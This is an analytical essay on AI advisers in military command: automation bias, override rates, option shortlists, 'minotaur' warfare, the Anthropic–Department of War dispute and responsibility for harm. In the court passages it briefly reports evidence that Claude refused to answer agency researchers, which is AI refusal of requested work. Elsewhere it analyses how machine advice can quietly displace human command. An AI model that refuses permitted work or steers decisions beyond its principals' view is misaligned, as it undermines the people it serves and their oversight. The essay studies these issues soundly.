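A commander could also consult models from different companies, without showing any model the others' answers. Hobbes gave rulers similar advice about human counsellors. Whether this helps depends on how different the models are. Models from different companies may still be similar, because companies train them on much of the same text and a headquarters would give them all the same intelligence reports.

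A staff can measure how often two models make the same mistakes by testing them on past questions whose answers it now knows. Suppose each model gets 20 out of 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four questions. If both are wrong on 15, the second model adds little, and the commander should treat their agreement almost as a single opinion.

Giving the models different evidence may help more than buying them from different companies. One could use satellite images and another diplomatic reports, so that a row of inflatable tanks would fool only the first. This takes more effort than asking the same question twice, and each model would have less information. For questions about an enemy's intentions, there may also be too few past cases to measure how often the models make the same mistakes.

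### Exercises without machines

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend keeping a way of working without AI, and War on the Rocks gives a practical reason for it. Data will probably get worse in a war against a strong enemy, and a staff that has lost the habit of planning unaided may be unable to plan when the network fails. Exercises without AI would prepare staffs for such failures. They would also provide the deliberate practice, in a setting where failure is safe, that Vold says intuition needs.

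It is not clear how much practice is enough. One exercise a year might show a staff how much skill it has lost without doing much to restore it. But if each headquarters scored its unaided plans the same way every year, the results would provide the evidence about loss of skill that is now missing.

A headquarters should also run exercises in which the machine works but is sometimes wrong. The research on consistently accurate automation suggests that officers who never see an error will stop looking for one. Organisers could plant a few serious faults in the system's advice, such as a supply ship that no longer exists, and count how many the staff finds. Renic similarly recommends testing for the points in a decision process where people are no longer able or inclined to reason ethically and override the system. Planted faults could reveal some of these points if they included moral ones,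 such as a plan that drops the medicine exemption without flagging it.

### Smaller staffs with experienced critics

War on the Rocks proposes a larger change, in which AI would allow a smaller headquarters staff. The cuts would fall mostly on people who collect data and assemble briefings. Those who coordinate the information and are accountable for it would largely remain, including officers experienced enough to challenge the machine. A smaller headquarters would also be easier to move and give off fewer electronic signals for an enemy to detect.

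The proposal fits the evidence in one respect, because somebody has to notice when the advice is wrong. At Nellis, it took experienced operators to find the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the software's options unworkable. But a smaller staff also has fewer people who might disagree, and War on the Rocks acknowledges that such a staff may lack the depth to cope if it loses a section chief during a crisis.

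Renic's first recommendation, by contrast, is that a decision process should have slack, meaning spare time and room for deliberation. He compares a process without it to the "just in time" supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic. The two ideas are compatible only if the hours saved on briefings give the remaining officers more time to think. If a headquarters used those hours to make more decisions per day, it would have fewer people to criticise each decision and less time for them to do so.

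The hardest problem is training future critics. Today's experienced planners learned to spot a bad fuel estimate partly by producing hundreds of estimates as junior officers. If machines take over that work, the proposal might succeed while the present generation serves, but there might later be too few people who can spot the machines' mistakes. An armed force could still have junior officers write estimates by hand as training, but it would then save fewer posts than it had hoped.

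War on the Rocks recommends that the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters first. The trial would be informative only if it lasted until its junior officers became senior, or at least included a yearly test of how well they can criticise a plan they did not write.

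## Who is in command if the machine's advice is nearly always followed?

Suppose an admiral accepts 97 of every 100 recommendations from her AI adviser. She signs every order herself, and her captains obey because of her rank. A visitor to her headquarters might still suspect that the software runs the fleet.

Whether the visitor is right depends on what command means. Formal command is the recognised right to decide, while effective command belongs to whoever's judgement determines the outcome. One way to test for effective command is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if the judgement had been different. If the admiral would have sent her ships wherever the system recommended, north or south, then its output determined where they went.

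In a human headquarters, too, the formal commander may not be the person who makes most of the decisions. Paul von Hindenburg headed the German army's high command from 1916, but historians usually credit much of its direction to his nominal deputy, Erich Ludendorff. Ludendorff was at least an officer whom the Kaiser could question, and the Kaiser removed him in October 1918.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that makes a similar distinction between what a commander has and what she does. Its five elements of command are responsibility, authority and accountability, which she has, and deciding and leading, which she does. An admiral who signs whatever the system recommends still has the first three but does much less deciding and leading.

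### What a low override rate can show

A low override rate does not by itself show that the admiral has lost effective command. If the system gives bad advice 3 times in 100, even a commander with perfect judgement would accept the other 97 recommendations.

Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them bad. One admiral examines all 1,000, while another rejects 30 at random to look independent.

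| | Admiral who examines the advice | Admiral who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 30 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 24 of 30 | about 1 of 30 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 6 of 970 | about 29 of 970 |

Two commanders can each override 3 per cent of the machine's recommendations, while only one of them changes the outcome in most cases where the machine is wrong. The useful figure is therefore the share of bad recommendations that a commander would catch.

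In real operations nobody knows at the time which recommendations are bad, so an armed force has to look for indirect evidence. It can ask whether the commander could have recognised a bad recommendation, had time to reject it, and had a real alternative.

Exercises with planted faults would measure how well a commander recognises bad advice. She also needs some information that has not passed through the system, because if the same software has filtered every report she receives, she has nothing to compare its recommendation with.

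A commander may not have time to check most of the advice she receives. Suppose the admiral receives 240 recommendations in a twelve-hour day, or one every three minutes, and a proper check takes fifteen minutes. She can check at most 48, or a fifth. If she catches 80 per cent of the bad ones she checks, but can't tell beforehand which ones need checking, she will catch only 16 per cent of all the bad ones. Decisions about going to war usually leave enough time for proper checks, but a warning of incoming missiles does not.

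A commander has a real alternative to the machine's plan only if she could act on it. If she rejects the plan at midnight and her staff can no longer write one unaided, she will have no plan in the morning. She may also accept a plan she doubts if the rules require her to justify every override in writing but let her accept advice without comment.

Elise Annett and James Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University, propose a similar standard in *Losing the Loop* (2026). They define meaningful involvement as a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs. They accept that people can exercise it either at the point of decision or earlier, through authority over the system's design. Authority over design is weaker in a crisis, because an official who approved the design two years ago could not have known what the enemy would do this week.

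### When a human in the loop only endorses

Armed forces often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a system cannot proceed until a person approves. This protects formal command. When AI systems only advise, Erskine and Miller expect humans to remain the "final arbiters" of whether to fight, but they fear that those humans will defer to the advice.

An officer may approve a machine's recommendation with very little judgement. Suppose her screen shows the recommendation, a confidence score and an "approve" button, and she has not seen the underlying reports or the options the system discarded. She could refuse, but she has no particular reason to, and automation bias makes refusal even less likely. Her approval then formally authorises the recommendation but adds almost no information to it.

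Annett and Giordano consider passive monitoring of this kind insufficient. They point out that slow procedures once forced commanders to pause and reflect, and that AI removes many of those pauses. Their remedies include decision logs that others can audit and compulsory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation. A checkpoint would give the officer time, but she would still need outside information and another plan. A log showing only that she approved at 14:05 is poor evidence that she exercised judgement. It would be better evidence if it also included her own view, written down before she saw the machine's advice.

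### Forty options cut to three

A system can also determine much of a decision without telling the commander what to choose. Suppose the government asks the admiral how to put more pressure on the enemy, and her AI adviser generates forty courses of action. Thirty-four use more force than the present blockade, and the other six involve waiting or opening talks. The system ranks all forty by how much oil each would stop within thirty days and shows her the top three: bombing the oil port, mining its approaches and seizing the terminal.

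Under no pressure, the admiral thinks for a day, rejects the system's first choice and decides to mine the approaches. But a ranking that measured only oil had already determined that she would use more force. If she did this every week, her override rate would be 100 per cent, yet the system would still have determined the most important decision each time, whether to use more force.

Counting halvings gives a rough measure of how much each of them narrowed the options. Reducing forty options to one takes about 5.3 halvings. The system did 3.7 of these by cutting forty options to three, and the admiral did 1.6 by choosing one of the three. By this measure, the system did about 70 per cent of the narrowing. The measure understates the system's influence here because it treats all options as equally important, and the system removed all six peaceful ones.

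How much the admiral loses by choosing from the shortlist depends on how closely the system's ranking matches her own priorities. If they matched perfectly, her favourite would head the shortlist and she would lose nothing. If they were unrelated, the best of the three options would, on average, rank only about tenth of the forty on her own list.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that power increasingly comes from the ability to structure choices by filtering information and sequencing options. She is writing mainly about constraining an enemy's choices, but the same methods can constrain a commander's. Annett and Giordano claim, without giving figures, that this has already happened in intelligence work, where machine-selected options narrowed what people considered before they began their review.

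Human staffs also shortlist options, so a commander's choice has always depended on what they leave out. But she can ask a staff officer which ideas he dropped, and he may mention one he was sorry to lose. He has probably also heard her say that she wants to avoid a wider war. The AI system applies only the criteria it was given or learned in training, and the commander may not know what they are.

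She can recover much of her influence by choosing the criteria before the system ranks anything. She can also require at least one option of each main kind, so the three might be a strike, a tighter blockade and an offer of talks. A quicker check is to read five of the 37 discarded options, picked at random. With six peaceful options among the 37, she would have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and would then know to ask why it was discarded.

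### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, popularised the idea that people and machines would fight as "centaurs". The centaur of Greek myth has a human head and torso on a horse's body, and in the military version a human directs the machine. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke instead predict "minotaurs", named after the monster with a bull's head on a human body, in which an AI system directs and humans carry out the work.

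Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss this prediction in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, where Henschke says that the machine would make the decision and people would do "the dirty work out in the field". He thinks machines are much more likely to make strategic decisions than to decide to kill a particular person, which has been the main concern in debate about military AI.

What machines already do well gives some support to the general picture. Software can draft a plan faster than any staff, as it did at Nellis, but boarding a suspicious tanker still takes sailors. If the unnamed sources on Iran are right, Maven's use there also partly fit the minotaur model, since people struck targets that the system had proposed. The evidence is weaker for strategy, because the published accounts of that war don't mention AI playing a part in the decision to start it.

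No machine holds formal command authority, so soldiers who carry out a machine's plan are formally obeying the officer who adopted it. Sparrow and Henschke could accept this reply and still be right about effective command, because software could produce every plan in an army whose officers sign every order.

A better reply is that people can still choose which decisions to hand over. Sparrow himself suggests that "Win this war" is the wrong level of decision to give to an AI system. This is consistent with the prediction, since people can foresee an arrangement and oppose it. In the same discussion, Lushenko says his research with Sparrow found that training could bring cadets to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. Henschke answers that soldiers' trust in a system does not show that it deserves their trust.

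Henschke hopes armies can teach soldiers when to question an AI system's commands. He compares this to training in the law of war, which he assumes many soldiers once thought too hard to teach. Such training would work only if a soldier who doubted the machine could take the question to an officer with the power to change the plan.

### Mission command and meaningful human command

Another reply to the minotaur argument is that good commanders already delegate decisions to human subordinates. In mission command, a commander states the aim and the limits and leaves subordinates to choose the means. The approach goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and NATO has made it its general philosophy of command. An admiral who tells a captain to keep tankers out of a strait, and lets him decide where to patrol, is still in command. By the same reasoning, she would still be in command if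 software chose the patrol line.

Hepworth and colleagues develop this idea as "meaningful human command". They contrast it with the better-known demand for "meaningful human control" over military machines, which they think assumes simple machines and close supervision. They argue that as machines do more on their own, the human's role moves from controlling each action to commanding. The commander sets the purpose, the desired end state and the acceptable risk.

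This answers part of the worry, because it shows that a commander can leave many decisions to others and remain in command. The answer works best where the aim is clear and the machine only chooses the means. At the strategic level, people are often still trying to decide the aim. If a minister has an AI adviser draft the aim too, and signs the draft, the system has done the part that mission command reserves for the commander.

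It is also unclear whether machines can be the kind of subordinate that mission command needs. Its principles include mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, which Australian doctrine treats as a duty. On whether machines can meet several of these principles, Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No", depending on the context. A language model can restate the admiral's intent and suggest a new patrol line when the weather changes. But unlike a captain, an AI system has no duty to her to follow that intent.

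Mission command can also protect junior officers. Hepworth and colleagues think that more plentiful data is pushing armies toward decentralised command. But the same data would let a headquarters use software to direct every platoon minute by minute. A lieutenant receiving these orders would have less freedom than mission command gives her, even if a general had approved the system. An army that wants to avoid minotaurs therefore has to protect the initiative of junior officers as well as the judgement of senior ones.

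In another version of human command, people do their thinking in advance. Devitt (2023) proposes this in *Meaningful Human Command* for autonomous weapons, which may act too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. Her model comes from medicine, where patients write down what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. Commanders would similarly study a system in simulations, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, then authorise what it may do.

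The proposal is less suited to advice about starting a war. Devitt's conditions for responsibility include knowledge and the ability to foresee consequences. A commander can foresee fairly well what a ship's defences will do to an incoming missile, but not every circumstance in which a government might consider war. Instructions written in advance may therefore not fit the circumstances that arise.

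### Delegating authority to a machine

Commanders can delegate tasks to a machine, but delegating authority is different. An admiral can have software work out fuel schedules. When she gives a captain authority over three ships, however, their crews acquire a duty to obey him, and he becomes accountable to her for how he uses that authority.

Under the American definition, only a person in military service can hold command, so a machine cannot, even if it passes Raz's test for authority. A legislature could change the rules to require soldiers to obey a system's output, but the authority would probably still belong to the people who made the rule. Similarly, when drivers stop at a red light, the authority over them belongs to the government that installed it, and drivers who object can complain to that government.

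A government can let machines in effect make a decision without delegating any authority to them. Erskine and Miller describe automated defences that could start a conflict by themselves, for example through a clash between uncrewed submarines or an automatic response to a cyber-attack. The official who approved such a system would still be formally in command, though she might be unaware that fighting had begun. Her legal responsibility would still have to be settled.

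### Civilian control and public trust

Civilian control of the military means that political leaders decide whether to fight and for what ends, while officers advise them and carry out their decisions. In a democracy, it also lets voters remove the people who chose a war. If a minister nearly always followed a machine's advice on such questions, voters could replace the minister and still get the same decisions if the next one followed it too.

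Machine advice could also strengthen civilian control. A defence minister usually depends on officers to tell her what is possible, and they may leave out options that their service dislikes. She could ask her own AI adviser whether a smaller operation would work, and then question the generals about it. She would then depend less on the officers but more on whoever built and configured the system.

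Legitimacy matters to people in the war zone too. Henschke imagines an invading force that obeys all the laws of war, perhaps on a humanitarian mission, but takes many of its strategic decisions from AI. He expects local civilians to distrust the force deeply, even if they only believe that it relies on AI in this way. Sparrow pictures a soldier at a checkpoint who says he is there because a computer told him to be. Sparrow adds that a computer will feel no regret, cannot stand trial and cannot explain a death to a grieving family.

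These predictions are plausible but untested. Sparrow allows that AI might help win people over if it reduced civilian deaths, and Henschke thinks distrust might fade as people grow used to the technology. Sparrow warns against taking such a change as proof that the early fears were silly. People who grow up with a technology may understand it better, or they may have stopped noticing what they lost because of it. Lushenko and colleagues also discuss a survey about drone strikes, in which American army chaplains' views of what was legal sometimes differed widely from their views of what was moral. A force could therefore satisfy its lawyers and still seem illegitimate to the people it governs.

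### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises to keep decisions in human hands concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping of China agreed on the need to keep the decision to use them under human control.

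Neither pledge is a treaty. Biden left office in January 2025, and neither binds his successor, so in 2026 the pledges hold only as far as the present leaders choose to keep them. They still have some value, because a government that has publicly made such a promise would find it more embarrassing to hand the decision to a machine.

The pledges also protect formal command better than effective command. A president could keep the Biden-Xi promise while an AI system filtered the warning data, estimated the enemy's intentions and shortlisted the responses. The American posture also covers the actions that inform the decision, but a person who only approves a machine's summary could still count as a human in the loop.

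A president who has minutes to respond to a warning would struggle to recognise bad advice or reject it in time, whether it came from software or from a general. AI could shorten the time further by making the adversary's forces faster, or lengthen it by detecting a launch sooner. A stronger pledge would specify what information must reach the president without passing through an AI system, and require at least one non-nuclear option.

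### How a supplier influences advice

The company that builds a model influences its advice before a commander types her first question. Its contract may forbid some uses, and it may train the model to refuse certain requests. Its training choices may also incline the model toward some recommendations. An officer can read the contract and will notice a refusal, but a slight preference for bombing over laying mines would be much harder to notice.

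Suppliers also change their rules. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. In February 2025, Google removed its promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Meta kept a public ban on military use but let defence partners work under looser policies. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels, making the line between supplier and staff less clear.

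### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic and the Department of War disputed how far a supplier may limit what armed forces do with its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

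Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He wrote that the limits were based on what the company knew about its models and were not meant to second-guess the department on operations. He also said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

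In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". In February he told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and said it is up to the commander-in-chief and his appointees to decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

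The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, claimed in a memorandum that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans.

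Limits set before an operation affect command differently from limits imposed during one. A shipyard that refuses to build minelayers takes an option away from an admiral but has no say in any battle. Anthropic's bans worked in much the same way, because they applied before any operation began, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. If a commander had to telephone the company during an operation, however, its answer would decide whether she could use the model as she wanted. That concern is the strongest part of the department's case. But Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the operational decision chain beyond the usage terms themselves.

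The department's supporters also argue from democratic accountability and military need. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic could reply that the department was free to buy from someone else, as Judge Lin noted, but that reply is weaker once forces depend on a model during a war.

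The department had acted under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the department's actions under the first were unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the second, 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find hostile intent. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

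Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law required malicious intent too. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. It accepted that the department could reasonably fear deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

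Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the department's version of Claude after delivery. The majority still held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

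On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Judge Lin's injunction against the first designation remains in force.

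Michael repeated the department's position on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. These restrictions are broader than the two uses in Judge Lin's account. A ban on battlefield management could exclude much of the planning work that commanders want from AI advisers, while a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would still allow most of it.

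Changing suppliers would remove Anthropic's restrictions, but another company's training would influence the advice. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. A company that accepts "any lawful use" still decides which answers to reward in training, and its model may leave talks off a shortlist. An armed force could look for differences between several companies' models by giving each the same forty courses of action and comparing which three it keeps.

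## Who answers for a decision taken on a machine's advice?

Suppose an AI adviser leaves talks off its shortlist, a minister picks a naval strike from the remaining options, and a war follows. The minister can say that nobody showed her the option of talks, her staff that they passed on the system's output, and the company that built it that it knew nothing about the harbour. All of them may be telling the truth, yet somebody should be answerable for the war, meaning that others can rightly demand that this person give reasons for it and bear blame for it.

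### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm occurs but no human meets the conditions for blame. We normally blame people for harm only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that it could happen. Matthias argued that the makers of a machine that learns from experience may meet neither condition, because they can't predict what it will do once it has learned.

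Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. In his example, an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, and the officer who launched it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

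An AI adviser can't bomb anyone without a human order, so at least one person could always have refused. Any gap in responsibility must therefore come mainly from what that person knew. Devitt (2022), who studies responsibility for civilian deaths, writes that to be morally responsible, people must be free to make the decision, aware of the situation and able to act on their intentions. Machine advice mostly affects awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that search engines influence what people see by ranking results. An AI adviser that ranks threats can shape a minister's picture of a crisis in the same way.

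Advice can also reduce a commander's control if it leaves her less time to decide. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Devitt holds that misinformed people are not to blame unless their own actions kept them from being properly informed. A minister who bought a system that nobody could explain to her, and then turned down a second opinion, has a poor defence. Machine advice therefore leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than an autonomous weapon does, but a gap remains when everyone took reasonable care and the advice was still wrong. The same gap arises when a careful human analyst misreads an enemy fleet, although an inquiry can at least ask him what he saw and why he believed it.

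### Blaming the commander for everything

The simplest answer is that the commander is wholly responsible because she gave the order. This rule has the advantages that everyone knows before the crisis who will have to answer for the decision, and that the commander has a strong reason to check the advice. Navies have long treated captains this way, and may relieve a captain of command if his ship runs aground while he is asleep.

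The main danger of this rule is that a human takes the blame for a failure that he or she only partly controlled, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

Devitt illustrates the danger with an experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software kept changing its classification of her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because frequent alarms distracted its test drivers. The year before, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The driver, who was on her phone, faced prosecution, but Uber did not. Devitt accepts that the driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, but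 points out that research since the Second World War has shown how badly people monitor machines that rarely fail.

Her military example is the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined twelve of the sixteen personnel involved. The charity that ran the hospital asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and, according to an account that Devitt cites, never got an answer. The example fits Elish's idea imperfectly, because one of the twelve was a general.

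Armies often explain civilian deaths as the work of a few bad apples. Devitt adds "cooked apples", meaning good people whose institution puts them in situations where they can hardly act well. They may take the blame unfairly, or blame themselves for more than they did. She proposes interviewing people who work with AI systems before those systems are used in war, with questions such as "At what decision points did you feel responsible?" The answers could reveal a badly designed process before anyone dies. They are weaker evidence of who is actually responsible, because a commander who picks from a slanted shortlist may feel entirely free.

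Elish's objection is a better defence for a junior officer than for a minister. An officer with three minutes to approve a warning did not choose the software or the deadline, whereas a minister can order a second estimate, wait a day or refuse to buy the system. The rule's other fault is the word "wholly", because more blame for one person does not mean less for another. If two people push a car over a cliff together, each can be fully to blame. Likewise, a minister can be fully answerable for a war while the engineer who hid a fault from her is also to blame.

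### What the law means by command responsibility

Command responsibility in law sounds like the rule that the commander answers for everything, but it is much narrower. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally responsible for her forces' crimes if three things are true:

1. Forces under her effective control committed a crime that the court can try, as a result of her failure to control them properly.
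2. She knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to do so.
3. She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or stop it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

For civilian superiors, prosecutors must show that they knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crime.

An AI adviser doesn't fit the role of the subordinate in Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The International Criminal Court tries only human beings, so a model can't commit a crime that the commander failed to prevent, and she can't refer it to a prosecutor. Article 28 also concerns what soldiers under the commander do, whereas an adviser's output does harm only through the commander's own order.

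A court would therefore ask what she ordered and believed. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake about the facts excuses her only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. A commander who bombed a school because she believed a machine's report that it was a barracks might escape conviction, even if she had been careless. Article 28 could still apply if her officers committed crimes while using the system and she should have known about them. Devitt cites a legal argument that a responsible commander must understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of the weapons her forces use.

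Human advisers can themselves be criminally liable. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who induce a crime or knowingly help others to commit one, under certain conditions. In 1949 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Ernst von Weizsäcker, the most senior civil servant in the German Foreign Office, partly because the ministry had told the SS that it had no objection to deporting Jews from France. He had not commanded the people who carried out the deportations. A headquarters that replaces such an official with software loses someone whom a court could punish for failing to object. The software's developer would rarely be prosecuted instead, because a developer would seldom know of the particular crime.

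Even fewer people can be held criminally responsible for the decision to go to war. Only people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime of aggression, so an officer who only gave advice would probably not be liable. Most of the legal responsibility for starting a war falls on the state.

### Proxy responsibility

Mitja Sienknecht, of the European University Viadrina in Germany, wants people to take responsibility for what machines do. Sienknecht (2024) introduced the idea of proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another that cannot bear it, much as parents do when they pay for a window their child has broken. The more autonomy a machine has, Sienknecht argues, the denser the network of these relationships around it must be. A later article, *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, proposes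 adding an AI oversight body to a state's process for deciding on war, so that individuals could bear this responsibility.

One advantage of the proposal is that it settles in advance who must answer if something goes wrong. An official who knows she will have to explain a system's false warnings has a reason to look for them beforehand. But promising to answer for a machine is different from deserving blame for its errors. Parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window owe the neighbour a new one even if they did nothing wrong and it would be unreasonable to blame them.

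An oversight official who could not have found the error would be a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. She could fairly be blamed only if she had access to the test results and the power to withdraw the system during a crisis, even against the minister's wishes. The minister might also deflect blame by telling the public that the oversight body had approved the software. It seems best to make the official responsible only for whether the AI adviser was fit to give advice, while the minister remains responsible for acting on that advice.

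### The duties of integrators

Sienknecht also co-wrote a more practical proposal, *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026), which distinguishes three groups of people around an AI system. Developers build the system, integrators fit it into a government's existing procedures, and users such as ministers and generals act on its output. Integrators may include engineers, lawyers and project managers. An earlier version (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) notes that after a failure people commonly blame either "design faults" or "user error", which leaves the integrators out.

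Their example of what happens without integrators is a 2025 leak that had nothing to do with AI. Senior American officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen on Signal, a messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic suggestion, and nobody had set up a way to check that each number belonged to the right person.

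Müller and colleagues set out ten "pillars" of responsible integration. They begin with whether a government should use the system for this purpose at all, and end with plans for emergencies. If a government wanted advice on war from a commercial language model, an integrator's tasks could include:

- finding out what text the developers trained it on, and whether an enemy could have planted any of it;
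- recording everything that goes into and comes out of the system;
- telling users where it performs badly, for example during nuclear escalation;
- requiring several independent human checks before an attack based on its advice, and a way to shut the system down;
- advising the government to have a restitution policy ready in case it attacks without justification.

These duties make blame easier to assign, because an inquiry can check whether a log exists or whether anyone warned the users. But they will be unfair if integrators lack the power to carry them out. Müller and colleagues recognise that a powerful user can overrule an integrator or have her dismissed.

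### The school at Minab

The attack on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026 shows how responsibility can spread across such a process, although it involved the choice of a target rather than the decision to go to war. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school, killing 123 children. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry blamed old intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI, especially Maven.

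The site had once been part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake.

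These reports support a claim about how people relied on AI, but do not establish that an AI system chose the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site, but the other summaries do not include this claim. In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, so all of this rests on unnamed sources.

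If the accounts are right, nobody had connected the database, which was a failure of integration. The staff also expected Maven to catch errors, which is a common problem when many people share a task. Suppose four people check a target in turn, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing that it is wrong. The error gets past all four about 6 per cent of the time. If each person relaxes because they expect the software to catch the error, and their chance of noticing it drops to 10 per cent, it gets past all four about 66 per cent of the time.

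It would be a poor excuse for any of the four to say that the others would probably have missed it too. Even if the other three stayed inattentive, one person who went back to checking properly would cut the figure from 66 to 36 per cent.

### "The system recommended it"

A state that goes to war also owes an explanation to people outside its headquarters. Its soldiers and citizens will suffer from the war, and the people it attacks will probably suffer more. It must also answer to other governments, since Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report any use of force in self-defence to the Security Council immediately. Müller and colleagues say it is entirely unclear whether the use of AI changes that duty.

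The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument that a machine asked why it did something can at best supply the causes, whereas moral responsibility requires reasons that can justify the act. Similarly, a prime minister who tells the public only that "the system recommended it" may be giving a true account of why they acted, but has not justified the decision.

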